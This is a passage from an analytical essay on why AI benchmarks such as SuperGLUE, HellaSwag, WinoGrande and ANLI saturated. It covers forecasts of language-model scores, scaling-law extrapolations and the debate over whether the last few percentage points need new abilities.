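The result also depended on MultiRC, where T5 had already beaten people by nearly nine points. Raffel and colleagues suspected that the metrics for MultiRC and ReCoRD favour machines. A model can learn from thousands of examples that the answer key tends to accept loosely worded options like the one about Susan's party, while a person has to guess. Without MultiRC, even the combined DeBERTa entry averages 0.7 points below people, and models don't match people until about a year later.

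### Three forecasts

On 9 August 2019, Metaculus opened *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), a forecasting question on whether one model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE by the following May. The 74 forecasters put the chance at 85%, with the middle half of their estimates between 78% and 92%.

The forecasters had reason to be confident. T5 came out while the question was open and scored less than a point below 90, with more than six months remaining. But no model reached 90 by the deadline, and the first scores above 90 came about eight months later. One wrong forecast is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, because events with an 85% chance should fail to happen about one time in seven. The delay is better evidence, and it supports the time version of the claim. Models had gained 18 points in five months, then took more than a year to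 gain the next 0.7.

By the summer of 2020, forecasters were more cautious. Barnett (2020), in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, asked when a model would match people on SuperGLUE. When the question closed on 1 November 2020, the median forecast of its 37 participants was 11 March 2021, 130 days later. A model did so on 30 December 2020, after 59 days.

This time progress was faster than expected, but that counts only slightly against the time version, because the Metaculus forecasters had put a quarter of their probability on dates before 26 December and the result came four days later. They were also predicting a gain of just half a point, so one pronoun question could have changed the date. Without MultiRC in the average, the result would have come long after 28 June 2021, the end of their middle range.

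In mid-December 2020, Metaculus opened another question, on the best SuperGLUE score as of 14 June 2021, and closed it two months later. The 71 forecasters' median was 90.46, with the middle half of the forecast between 90.3 and 90.79, and they gave a score above 94 a 0.5% chance. The actual score was 90.4.

That forecast was very accurate, but it was also easy to make because DeBERTa's 90.3 was on the leaderboard before the question closed. Someone who predicted no change would have missed by only 0.1. The forecasters deserve some credit for not expecting another jump, since four months at the pace of 2019 would have added about 14 points. But by early 2021, the curve had been nearly flat for more than a year. They didn't foresee the plateau in August 2019, when a warning would have been more useful.

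### Why the score stalled near 91

A slow finish could mean that the remaining questions were harder, that noise in the answer keys had capped the scores, or that researchers had moved on to other tests. The scores on individual tasks help distinguish these explanations. Where a task has two metrics, the table averages them.

| Task | People | BERT++ | T5 | DeBERTa, combined | Vega v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
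| WSC | 100.0 | 64.3 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 73.8 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| CB | 97.4 | 87.6 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 79.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 71.7 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 79.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 47.1 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 75.3 |

Between T5 and Vega v2, the average shortfall on WSC, COPA, CB and RTE fell from 5.9 points to 1.8, while on the other four tasks it stayed at about 15.6. The overall score combines the two groups, and its slow rise on the leaderboard is not much like the record of either.

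Other models did somewhat better than Vega v2 on the tasks where it made no progress. T-NLRv5 reached 96.2 on ReCoRD, and ST-MoE-32B reached 92.4 on BoolQ and 77.7 on MultiRC. The best scores on each task among the top ten models of October 2022 average 92.1. That figure probably includes some luck, but it suggests that 91.3 was not a hard limit.

#### Harder questions

If difficulty were the main problem, models should have got stuck on WSC and COPA. People scored 100% on both, and BERT++ trailed them by 36 points on WSC and 26 on COPA, the two widest gaps among the eight tasks.

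Models nonetheless went most of the way from 94% or 95% to 100% on both. On WSC, the error rates of the five T5 models, from smallest to largest, were 29.5%, 19.2%, 13.7%, 9.6% and 6.2%, so each roughly fourfold increase in size removed about a third of the remaining errors. This fits a power law with no floor and is evidence against the stronger cost version, at least up to 94%. Vega v2 then reached 98.6% with fewer parameters than the largest T5.

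Progress on these tasks also slowed when measured in calendar time. The average shortfall across WSC, COPA, CB and RTE halved about every five months in the year between BERT and T5, and about every 21 months after that. The overall score implies a much sharper slowdown, to ten years per halving.

Even that estimate is shaky because it depends on so few questions. About three-quarters of the final point, from DeBERTa's 90.3 to Vega v2's 91.3, came from roughly 13 questions: four on CB, five on COPA and four on WSC. Zhong and colleagues had targeted the small tasks with a method that starts training on one task from what the model learned on a related one. For instance, they found that RTE was a good starting point for COPA.

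#### Noise in the answer keys

MultiRC and WiC account for two-thirds of the 8.7 points that Vega v2 missed. On MultiRC, models had been well ahead of people since 2019, but a perfect score is unlikely under the strict metric, which counts a question as correct only if the model judges every option correctly. A few doubtful options can therefore make a model fail many questions. If a model judges each option correctly 92% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five options of a question right only 66% of the time.

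Models never caught up with people on WiC. The seven best models of October 2022 all scored between 77.1 and 77.9, although they ranged from 1.5 billion to 540 billion parameters. With 1,400 test questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Gains on WiC generally grew with model size across T5, then nearly stopped. The steps between T5's five sizes added 1.4, 1.0, 2.8 and 4.8 points, ending at 76.9, but PaLM, which is 49 times the size of the largest T5, added only half a point more. If the remaining questions were simply harder, the gains should have tapered off as models grew. PaLM differs from T5 in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the sudden stop looks more like a limit set by the answer key. The questions come from dictionaries and similar databases, whose editors often divide a word's meanings more finely than ordinary readers would.

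CB also suggests that noise in the answer key limits scores. Wang and colleagues kept only CB items on which more than 80% of annotators agreed, and models got within about a point of 100 on it. Julian Michael, another of SuperGLUE's creators, has also stressed the role of noise ceilings. The main objection is that people can score badly on a task because it is difficult, and it may be difficult for models for the same reason. Only carefully relabelling the WiC questions could settle how much of the gap is due to errors in the answer key.

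Models can reach a noise ceiling without understanding every question they answer correctly. Bowman noted in a 2020 talk that models may simply be better than people at predicting the most common answer to a subjective question. T5 also still trailed people on SuperGLUE's diagnostic set, which doesn't count towards the SuperGLUE score. The talk gives an example from that set: "I ate pizza with some friends" does not imply "I ate some friends".

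#### Researchers moving on

Loss of interest is a better explanation for the end of the record than for the slowdown before it. Baidu, Microsoft, Google and JD.com submitted new models in 2021 and 2022, when the score was already nearly flat. They may have put in less effort than teams did in 2019, but the leaderboard has no data on effort.

Researchers had good reasons to leave the SuperGLUE leaderboard. In January 2021 Bowman told VentureBeat that SuperGLUE was unlikely to detect further progress "beyond a small remaining margin", and that no successor was planned for the near term. Attention was also shifting to models that need no fine-tuning. GPT-3 scored about 72 on SuperGLUE in the few-shot setting in 2020, no better than BERT++, so the leaderboard was a poor place to show what was new about GPT-3.

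Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, a yearly survey of the field, described SuperGLUE as "continuing to saturate". In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a Stanford HAI interview about the survey, the interviewee said that scores on most of the benchmarks reviewed had improved only minimally that year. The best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, had risen by 0.1 points.

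CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Vega v2's 91.3 as the top score and reports no meaningful new submissions since late 2022. Developers of newer models report results on other tests, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how many of the remaining 8.7 points a current model would get.

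## GPT-3's scores and a 2020 forecast of when larger models would reach 90%

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, fine-tuned models were within a point of the human baseline on SuperGLUE. GPT-3 attempted every task with the same weights and a few examples in its prompt, and it scored 71.8. Models without fine-tuning therefore still had much room to improve, and this time several people wrote down how they expected scores to rise.

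Google engineers Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that GPT-3 was the first demonstration of what large models could do in few-shot testing.

### Eight sizes of the same model

GPT-3 was given at most 100 examples of a task, and usually fewer, so it had little chance to learn the annotators' habits. OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran all eight on about fifty tests. Forecasters could therefore plot the scores on each test against model size.

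The table below has the few-shot scores of four of the eight sizes.

| Test | Chance | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGLUE, development questions | – | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| LAMBADA | about 0 | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | about 0 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
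| HellaSwag | 25 | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 51.3 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| ARC, harder set | 25 | 25.5 | 36.7 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| Two-digit addition | about 0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 | – |
| ANLI, third round | 33 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| WiC | 50 | 49.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 55.3 | 76.1 |

In LAMBADA, the model supplies the last word of a passage. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and ARC of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. In HellaSwag, the model chooses what happens next. In one example, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In a typical WinoGrande question, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and the model decides who "he" is.

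Most scores rose fairly steadily with model size, but a few hardly moved. On WiC, SuperGLUE's test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test questions, no better than chance. ANLI uses sentence pairs that annotators wrote to fool earlier models, and on all three of its rounds every model size up to 13 billion parameters stayed within three points of chance. GPT-3 scored only 0.44% at spelling reversed words forwards, such as turning "taefed" into "defeat".

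Low scores don't always mean that a model lacks the ability. Without any examples, all eight sizes of GPT-3 scored zero on WiC, although random guessing would score 50%. Presumably they weren't producing either of the accepted answers. On LAMBADA, adding examples lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. The examples had a blank to fill in, which showed that the answer was a single word, but only the larger models benefited much from this hint.

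Some test questions had also leaked into the training text because a bug stopped OpenAI from removing all the overlaps. When OpenAI rescored GPT-3 on only the questions with no detected overlap, its scores fell by three points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and by less than half a point on LAMBADA. Leaks therefore probably explain little of the rise in scores with model size.

Two-digit addition is the clearest exception to the last-5% claim in GPT-3's results. The 6.7-billion-parameter version got 11.9% of the sums right, the 13-billion version 55.5%, and the 175-billion version all 2,000. Subtraction rose from 52.4% to 98.9% between the 13-billion and 175-billion versions. Once a model can carry out the procedure, it can do nearly every sum, so no separate group of hard questions remains. Questions about everyday events or science can't be answered with a single procedure,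 and GPT-3 still scored far below 95% on those.

### How Finnveden turned the scores into a forecast

Later that year, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) projected the scores of much larger models from those of the eight GPT-3 sizes. Its method has four steps, each with a choice that affects when the curves reach 90%.

First, Finnveden put all the tests on one scale. He sorted them into eleven categories and corrected the scores for guessing as in the first section, except that the maximum wasn't always 100%. For tests with a known human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation, he had no good data, so he guessed the maximum. He then averaged the categories with equal weight so that the ten arithmetic tests wouldn't dominate. This meant, however, that all of SuperGLUE counted no more than one set of 374 word analogies.

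On this scale, 90% on a two-way test with a maximum of 100% means 95% accuracy.

The second step was to choose what to plot the scores against. Model size would have been misleading because all eight versions had trained on the same amount of text, which was more than the small models needed for their size and barely enough for the largest. A curve drawn against size would therefore underestimate what larger models could do with enough text.

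GPT-3's error rate on HellaSwag fell from 28.7% with 13 billion parameters to 20.7% with 175 billion. If the error kept falling by the same proportion with each roughly 13-fold increase in size, a model would need to be about 80,000 times larger than the 175-billion version to reach 95% accuracy.

Finnveden plotted the scores against language-modelling loss instead. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its loss on that token is three bits, and if it is certain of the right token, its loss is zero. Averaging loss over a large text gives each model a single number that reflects both its size and its training. The approach assumes that two models with equal loss do about equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little.

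In the third step, he fitted straight lines and S-curves to the scores, with loss on a logarithmic scale. The S-curves ran from 0% to 100% and were steepest at 50%. He left ANLI, arithmetic and word scrambling out of the straight-line forecasts because their scores clearly didn't follow straight lines, and he left only ANLI out of the S-curves.

The choice of curve largely determines whether a forecast treats the last 5% as the hardest. On a straight line, gaining five points takes the same multiple of compute whether the model starts from 50% or 90%. On an S-curve, going from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as many tenfold increases in compute as going from 50% to 55%. As Finnveden pointed out, the S-curve turns into the power law from the first section near the top. It therefore assumes that each of the last points takes more compute, but not that each halving of the error rate takes a larger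 multiple of compute than the one before.

He expected the straight lines to reach milestones above 90% too early, because he thought progress would slow before then. The S-curves were his middle guess, though he thought they were more likely to be too low than too high. GPT-3's scores still looked close to straight lines, and he thought they might continue that way up to 80% or 90%, whereas the S-curves bent much sooner. He called this "really just speculation".

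In the last step, Finnveden converted loss into compute using a formula that OpenAI had fitted to earlier models. The formula predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Under the formula, reaching a given loss takes the least compute when D increases in proportion to N^0.74. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 5.5 times as much text and 55 times as much compute.

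Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been "somewhat surprised" if a hundredfold increase had been enough. He thought near-maximum scores were more likely than not with five or six orders of magnitude more compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and cheaper hardware might eventually lower that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

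### What PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 scored

In April 2022 Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graph without refitting the curves. He reported in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* that PaLM's average score was right on the S-curve trend. It scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, on the trend in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and below it on factual questions, pronoun questions and passage completion.

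The S-curves used only GPT-3's scores, so PaLM's scores were an independent test of them. They gave no sign that the curves were too low. If anything, the curves were slightly too high, because PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and Finnveden would have expected better training methods to lift it above the trend. He also gave the average little weight, because a different mix of tests could have changed it.

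He updated the graph again in May 2023. Google had only reported PaLM-2's scores with a single example in the prompt, and he had to estimate its training compute from a leaked size, but its average was again close to the trend. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than twenty tests:

| Test | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 compared with the S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
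| ARC, harder set | 51.5 | 96.3 | above |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 95.3 | on it |
| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 87.5 | below |
| DROP | 36.5 | 80.9 | below |

DROP questions combine reading with arithmetic. In one, a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the model must calculate how far the price exceeded the estimate.

GPT-4's average on these tests was on trend, but this was a weaker check on the 2020 forecast than PaLM had been. Finnveden had by then refitted the S-curves to include PaLM's scores. He had also replaced OpenAI's formula with a newer one from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, which predicts faster progress:

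reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

Reducible loss is the part of the loss that better models can still remove. For GPT-3, the first term is about 0.06 and the second about 0.25, so most of its reducible loss came from training on too little text. Training the same model on ten times as much text would cut its reducible loss by 38%, compared with about 11% for training a model ten times as large on the same text.

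This helps to explain why models reached high HellaSwag scores so much sooner than the results from GPT-3's different sizes suggested. GPT-4 passed 95% with roughly 64 times GPT-3's training compute, according to the estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Finnveden used. Extrapolating from model size alone gave a factor of 80,000. Other improvements in training surely contributed, and leaked test questions may have as well. An extrapolation from the slow gains between GPT-3's two largest versions would have greatly overestimated the compute needed for the last points.

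The ARC result was even more surprising. The last increase in GPT-3's size, by a factor of 13, had added only seven points. GPT-4 then raised the score from about 50% to 96.3%, before developers began training models to work through long chains of reasoning.

In the discussion of the 2023 update, one reader took the GPT-4 graph to mean that 95% was less than two orders of magnitude of compute away. Finnveden preferred the graph fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM because it was based on more tests. He put 90% about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three. By those estimates, going from 90% to 95% would take about 100 times as much compute. On a single S-curve with that slope, going from 50% to 55% would take about 3.5 times as much.

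Whether models have reached those levels depends on how we average the scores. GPT-4's raw scores on the four tests averaged 90.0% in March 2023. Corrected for guessing, with 100% as the maximum, the average was about 86%, up from 50% for GPT-3. GPT-4 was past 95% on ARC and HellaSwag when Finnveden made the estimate, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached 91.6% on DROP in December 2024. Developers of later models have reported scores on only a few of the original tests, so nobody can say when the full average passed 90% or 95%, or how much compute it took.

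Another 2020 forecast has run into the same problem. In August 2020, Metaculus asked when a model would beat people on SuperGLUE without fine-tuning (*When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?*, 2020). When the question closed at the end of 2021, the median forecast from 47 forecasters was 30 June 2023, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2022 to March 2025.

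The question was still unresolved in August 2025, after both of those dates. That is only weak support for the time version of the claim, because developers had largely stopped reporting SuperGLUE scores by then, and a model capable of passing may not have been tested. Few-shot models also have little chance to learn the labelling conventions of tasks such as WiC and MultiRC.

### Caballero's objection to the S-curves

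Ethan Caballero objected in the 2023 discussion that S-curves don't extrapolate the performance of neural networks accurately. He recommended the formula that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, had proposed. It joins several power laws end to end. With a single join, or "break", it is:

error = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The variable x is whatever researchers are scaling up, such as compute or training data, and a is the error that no amount of scaling removes. While x is well below d, the last bracket is close to 1, and the reducible error falls as a power law with exponent c₀. Once x is well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The value of f sets how sharply the exponent changes. Without the last bracket, the formula is the power law with an error floor from the first section.

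The S-curve Finnveden used is symmetrical, so the climb from 90% to 95% covers the same horizontal distance on the graph as the climb from 5% to 10%. If scores rise slowly at first, the curve predicts that they will also rise slowly near the top. A broken power law doesn't assume this symmetry, so the error near the top can fall faster or more slowly than the early scores would suggest.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four rivals on 20 language tasks. They fitted each formula to results from smaller amounts of training data and used it to predict results for larger amounts. Theirs was the most accurate on 75% of the tasks, and the best rival was the most accurate on 10%. Another rival, which includes Finnveden's kind of S-curve as a special case, was the most accurate on none. This is direct evidence for the objection, but only ten of the 20 results were for question-answering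 and similar tests. All ten came from a model with 262 million parameters, which is too small to provide much evidence about tests that are nearly solved.

Finnveden replied that his data points looked much too noisy to extend a line from the last few. A practical compromise might be to fit a separate power law to the scores above about 50%. He took the objection to mean that the speed at which models improve from chance tells us little about how fast they approach the maximum, which he found plausible. The ARC results support this view, since GPT-3's scores between 25% and 52% did little to predict the later score of 96%.

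However, the broken power law wouldn't have fixed the 2020 forecast. Caballero and colleagues fitted it to GPT-3's results at seven model sizes and used it to predict the eighth. It worked well for some tests, but they found that many others would need considerably more than seven data points because scores vary too much between training runs.

More data doesn't always help either. When Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when they had results for training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed results up to about 415. A forecaster who has only seen results from before a sharp break can't predict the break, whether it speeds progress up or slows it down.

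### Does scale add abilities or steady the old ones?

These curves show how fast scores rise, but not what changes in the models to raise them. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* (July 2021) that making models larger mostly makes them more reliable at things small models can already do some of the time. On this view, a small model already has an ability but uses it in, say, 10% of cases, and a slightly larger one uses it in 11%.

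The argument is that training penalises a model most for the text it predicts worst, so any extra capacity goes first to its greatest weaknesses. A model should therefore become passable at almost everything while it is still small, then gradually improve at all of it. Scores in most rows of the GPT-3 table do rise this way.

The blogger also thought that few-shot tests exaggerated the difference between large and small models, because a larger model is better both at the task and at inferring the task from the prompt. GPT-3 did about as well on most tests as a fine-tuned BERT, a model 500 times smaller. In the comments on *larger language models may disappoint you*, the researcher janus gave an example of how much the prompt can affect a score. GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time after a plain description of the task and 50% of the time after ten examples. When janus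 presented the task as Python documentation, with no examples, GPT-3 succeeded 76% of the time.

If larger models mainly become more consistent, that counts against the capability version of the last-5% claim on ordinary tests, because the remaining mistakes would be lapses that more scale would keep reducing. But nostalgebraist also described a more pessimistic possibility, in which the abilities people care about most might emerge only in "the very last tiny sliver of loss", just above the point where text becomes unpredictable. Models could then improve over many orders of magnitude of compute without acquiring those abilities.

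When the post appeared in November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it and had added corrections. The draft had said that nobody knew what GPT models could do when properly trained for a task, but a March 2021 paper described a way of tuning the prompt that made them competitive on SuperGLUE with BERT models of similar size. The draft had also called arithmetic the only known case of a sudden jump. The blogger wrote that without knowing of BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Its preliminary results, presented in May 2021, included two tasks that improved smoothly and two that jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

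The discussion with janus produced a possible explanation for such jumps. If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A small, steady gain on single steps can therefore look like a new ability on the whole task. nostalgebraist suggested that this might explain GPT-3's arithmetic, since a sum may require several steps inside the model. The explanation fits the idea that scale mostly makes models more reliable, but it makes that idea less reassuring as a forecast, because more reliable models can suddenly do tasks they couldn't do before.

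#### Gwern's case that the last bits matter most

The writer Gwern also believed that the most valuable abilities come with the last reductions in loss, but expected larger models to reach them. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) describes a model learning to predict text one character at a time. At first it needs eight bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about five, and learning words and spelling brings it to three or four. By about two bits, its sentences have started to make sense, and each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes longer.

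The remaining prediction errors add few bits to a model's loss but are important to a reader. If a model guesses at random between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman named Janelle, the guess adds one bit, which is less than 0.02 bits per character in a sentence of about 70 characters. Forgetting whether someone in a story is alive or dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, because the mistake so rarely affects a prediction. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model could reach that level only by learning to reason about the remaining cases.

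This also explains how a benchmark score can change a lot while loss barely moves. WinoGrande consists entirely of sentences in which the model must work out who or what a word refers to, so a skill that lowers loss on ordinary text by less than 0.02 bits per character can raise the score from 50% to nearly perfect.

Gwern and nostalgebraist therefore disagreed mainly about price. Gwern's evidence was that GPT-3 had gained a great deal from one affordable increase in scale. Gwern's essay says this increase halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. Measured the second way, GPT-2's loss would be about 2.3, so the true drop was about a quarter. The correction strengthens Gwern's argument, because it means a smaller drop in loss produced the same gains. Finnveden's graph gives a loss of about 2.2 for the GPT-3 version closest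 in size to GPT-2, which got 4.5% of two-digit additions right. The full-size GPT-3, with a loss about a fifth lower, got 100%.

Later progress has fit Gwern's view better than that of nostalgebraist, who had predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". Two years after GPT-3, Gwern (2022) wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the scaling curves still hadn't bent, and suggested mathematics as an area where models might suddenly improve. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

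But scale was only part of the cause. The systems that did this had also been trained to reason step by step, and could check and discard their own attempts. In the exchange with janus, nostalgebraist had similarly compared human thought to a "babbler" that produces ideas and a "critic" that rejects most of them, and suspected that a language model would work better as one part of such a system. The prediction about reasoning was wrong, but the doubt that text prediction alone would be enough may have been partly right.

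Gwern's human yardstick has also held up poorly. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence compared models with people on the task the models train for, and the models did much better. A model can apparently get below human loss because it knows so many facts and styles, while still making reasoning mistakes that a person would not. One of the reasons for doubt Gwern listed in 2020 was that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to think. Loss is useful for placing models on a graph, as Finnveden did, but matching human loss doesn't show that a model has gained the abilities needed for the last few points of a test.

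## Tests built from the questions models got wrong

If the last few questions a benchmark's top models miss need abilities that models lack, a test made only of such questions should stay hard for a long time. Researchers have built several tests close to this, some by adversarial filtering, which keeps the questions that a chosen model gets wrong. Before that, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed questions that he thought a program could answer only with common sense.

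| Test | Chance | Early score | People | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 50% | 52.8% (2016) | 92.1% or 96.5% | 90.1% (November 2019) |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47.3% (May 2019) | 95.6% | 95.3% (March 2023) |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 79.1% (2019) | 94.0% | 91.2% (by 2022) |
| ANLI, average of three rounds | 33% | 56.1% (model from 2020) | – | 77.9% (November 2026) |

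Models have come close to the human score on every test that has one. Scores have risen most slowly on ANLI, which has no human score.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In Levesque's best-known question, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, works only half the time. Levesque expected a program would need to know something about objects and containers.

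In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the history of the test, which some of them helped create. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for its sentences without getting any closer to understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge.

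For years no program solved the Winograd Schema Challenge. At its only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a related set of pronoun questions. Kocijan and colleagues raised the score on the original questions to 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

Some forecasters expected this. In *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*, Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus users to predict the top score at the next contest, and the 77 forecasters settled on 88.7%. The contest was never held, so the question resolved as ambiguous. It stayed open until May 2020, so the forecast may include updates made after models had passed 90%.

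Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had not been an adequate test of common sense, partly because 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. If a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people repair roofs and not trees. But a model that got those 37 right and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%. They thought the bigger mistake was assuming that a program must solve the sentences the way a person does.

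That judgment covered models from 2022 and earlier, and one could argue instead that they had picked up some common sense. The disagreement matters little for the capability version of the last-5% claim, because experts said in advance which questions would need an ability the models lacked, and models then answered about 90% of them after more pretraining and fine-tuning.

### HellaSwag and WinoGrande: filtering by machine

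*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering with a test in which a model picks the most likely next event. People scored 88% and the best models under 60%. Within months, BERT scored over 86%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT picked the right ending to a story. When they hid the beginning of each story and showed BERT only the four possible endings, it still scored 74.8%, down from 86.7%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had largely learned to recognise that model's style.

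They then built a harder test in the same format:

1. They took the opening of a video caption or a how-to article, together with its real continuation.
2. OpenAI's first GPT model wrote many wrong endings for each opening.
3. They split the questions at random and trained BERT on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the other 20%, they replaced the wrong endings that BERT spotted easily with different machine-written ones.
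5. They repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
6. Crowdworkers read the results, and the researchers replaced wrong endings that people found realistic.

In one of the finished questions, a man takes out a sharpening stone and explains how to sharpen a knife. In the right ending, he stops and cuts slivers of paper to show how sharp the knife is. BERT gave a probability close to 1 to a wrong ending, in which he "uses a sharpener to smooth out the stone using the knife".

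Zellers and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take to reach the human score by plotting existing models' accuracy against the logarithm of their pretraining compute and extending the line. Their estimate was a billion hours on a fast 2019 graphics card, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved. GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of the human score less than four years later.

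The estimate was roughly right about the compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used around 2 × 10^25 operations. If the graphics card manages 5 to 20 trillion operations a second, a plausible range, it would take between 300 million and 1.1 billion hours to train GPT-4. The estimate sounds absurd now because developers used far more chips, and far faster ones.

GPT-4 scored 95%, near this straight line. The later percentage points therefore took vastly more compute than the early ones, but the last few took only about as much as the line predicted. This is only moderate evidence, because GPT-4 had other advantages over the models of 2019. Some HellaSwag questions are also faulty, so the last few points may not mean much.

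*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) applies a different filter to questions like Levesque's. The researchers collected 77,000 questions from crowdworkers and kept the 53,000 that passed checks by other workers. They used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa and then discarded them. RoBERTa turned each remaining question into a list of numbers, and 64 simple classifiers predicted the answers from the numbers alone. Each classifier was trained on 10,000 randomly chosen questions and tested on the others. The researchers then removed questions that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time, up to 500 per round, starting with those they got right most often. They repeated the process until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal, which left 12,282.

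The filter removed a question saying that William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. "Weak" is negative, and so is the description of William, so a model can match the tone without using any knowledge of climbing. The filter kept a question about a child who screams after a baby bottle and a toy fall. The question continues, "Since the child was hungry, it stopped his crying", and the model has to pick whether "it" is the bottle or the toy.

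RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test after training on 41,000 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that models of the day would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues reported 91.2% for UNICORN, a fine-tuned model. The gap to the human score had shrunk from 14.9 points to 2.8. Models without fine-tuning have scored lower. The best of those listed in *WinoWhat* (2025) is GPT-4, at 87.5%.

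### ANLI: three rounds of trick questions

For the ANLI test, described in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers searched for statements that a model would misjudge. Each worker read a short passage and wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the statements that had fooled the model, and only those that passed could go into the test.

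The researchers targeted BERT in the first round. For the second, they switched to RoBERTa models that they had also trained on the first round's questions. For the third, they added the second round's questions to the training data and broadened the passages from Wikipedia to news, fiction and other kinds of text.

In the first round, a passage describes the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the statement is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia". This is correct, but BERT answered "neither", perhaps because of the odd phrase. In the second round, a worker read about the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film of the same name, and wrote that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". That was true in 2019, and the answer key still lists it as correct, although the films are now 48 and 22. In the third round, a passage reports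 that a biker hit a lamppost, and the statement is "The Lamppost was stationary".

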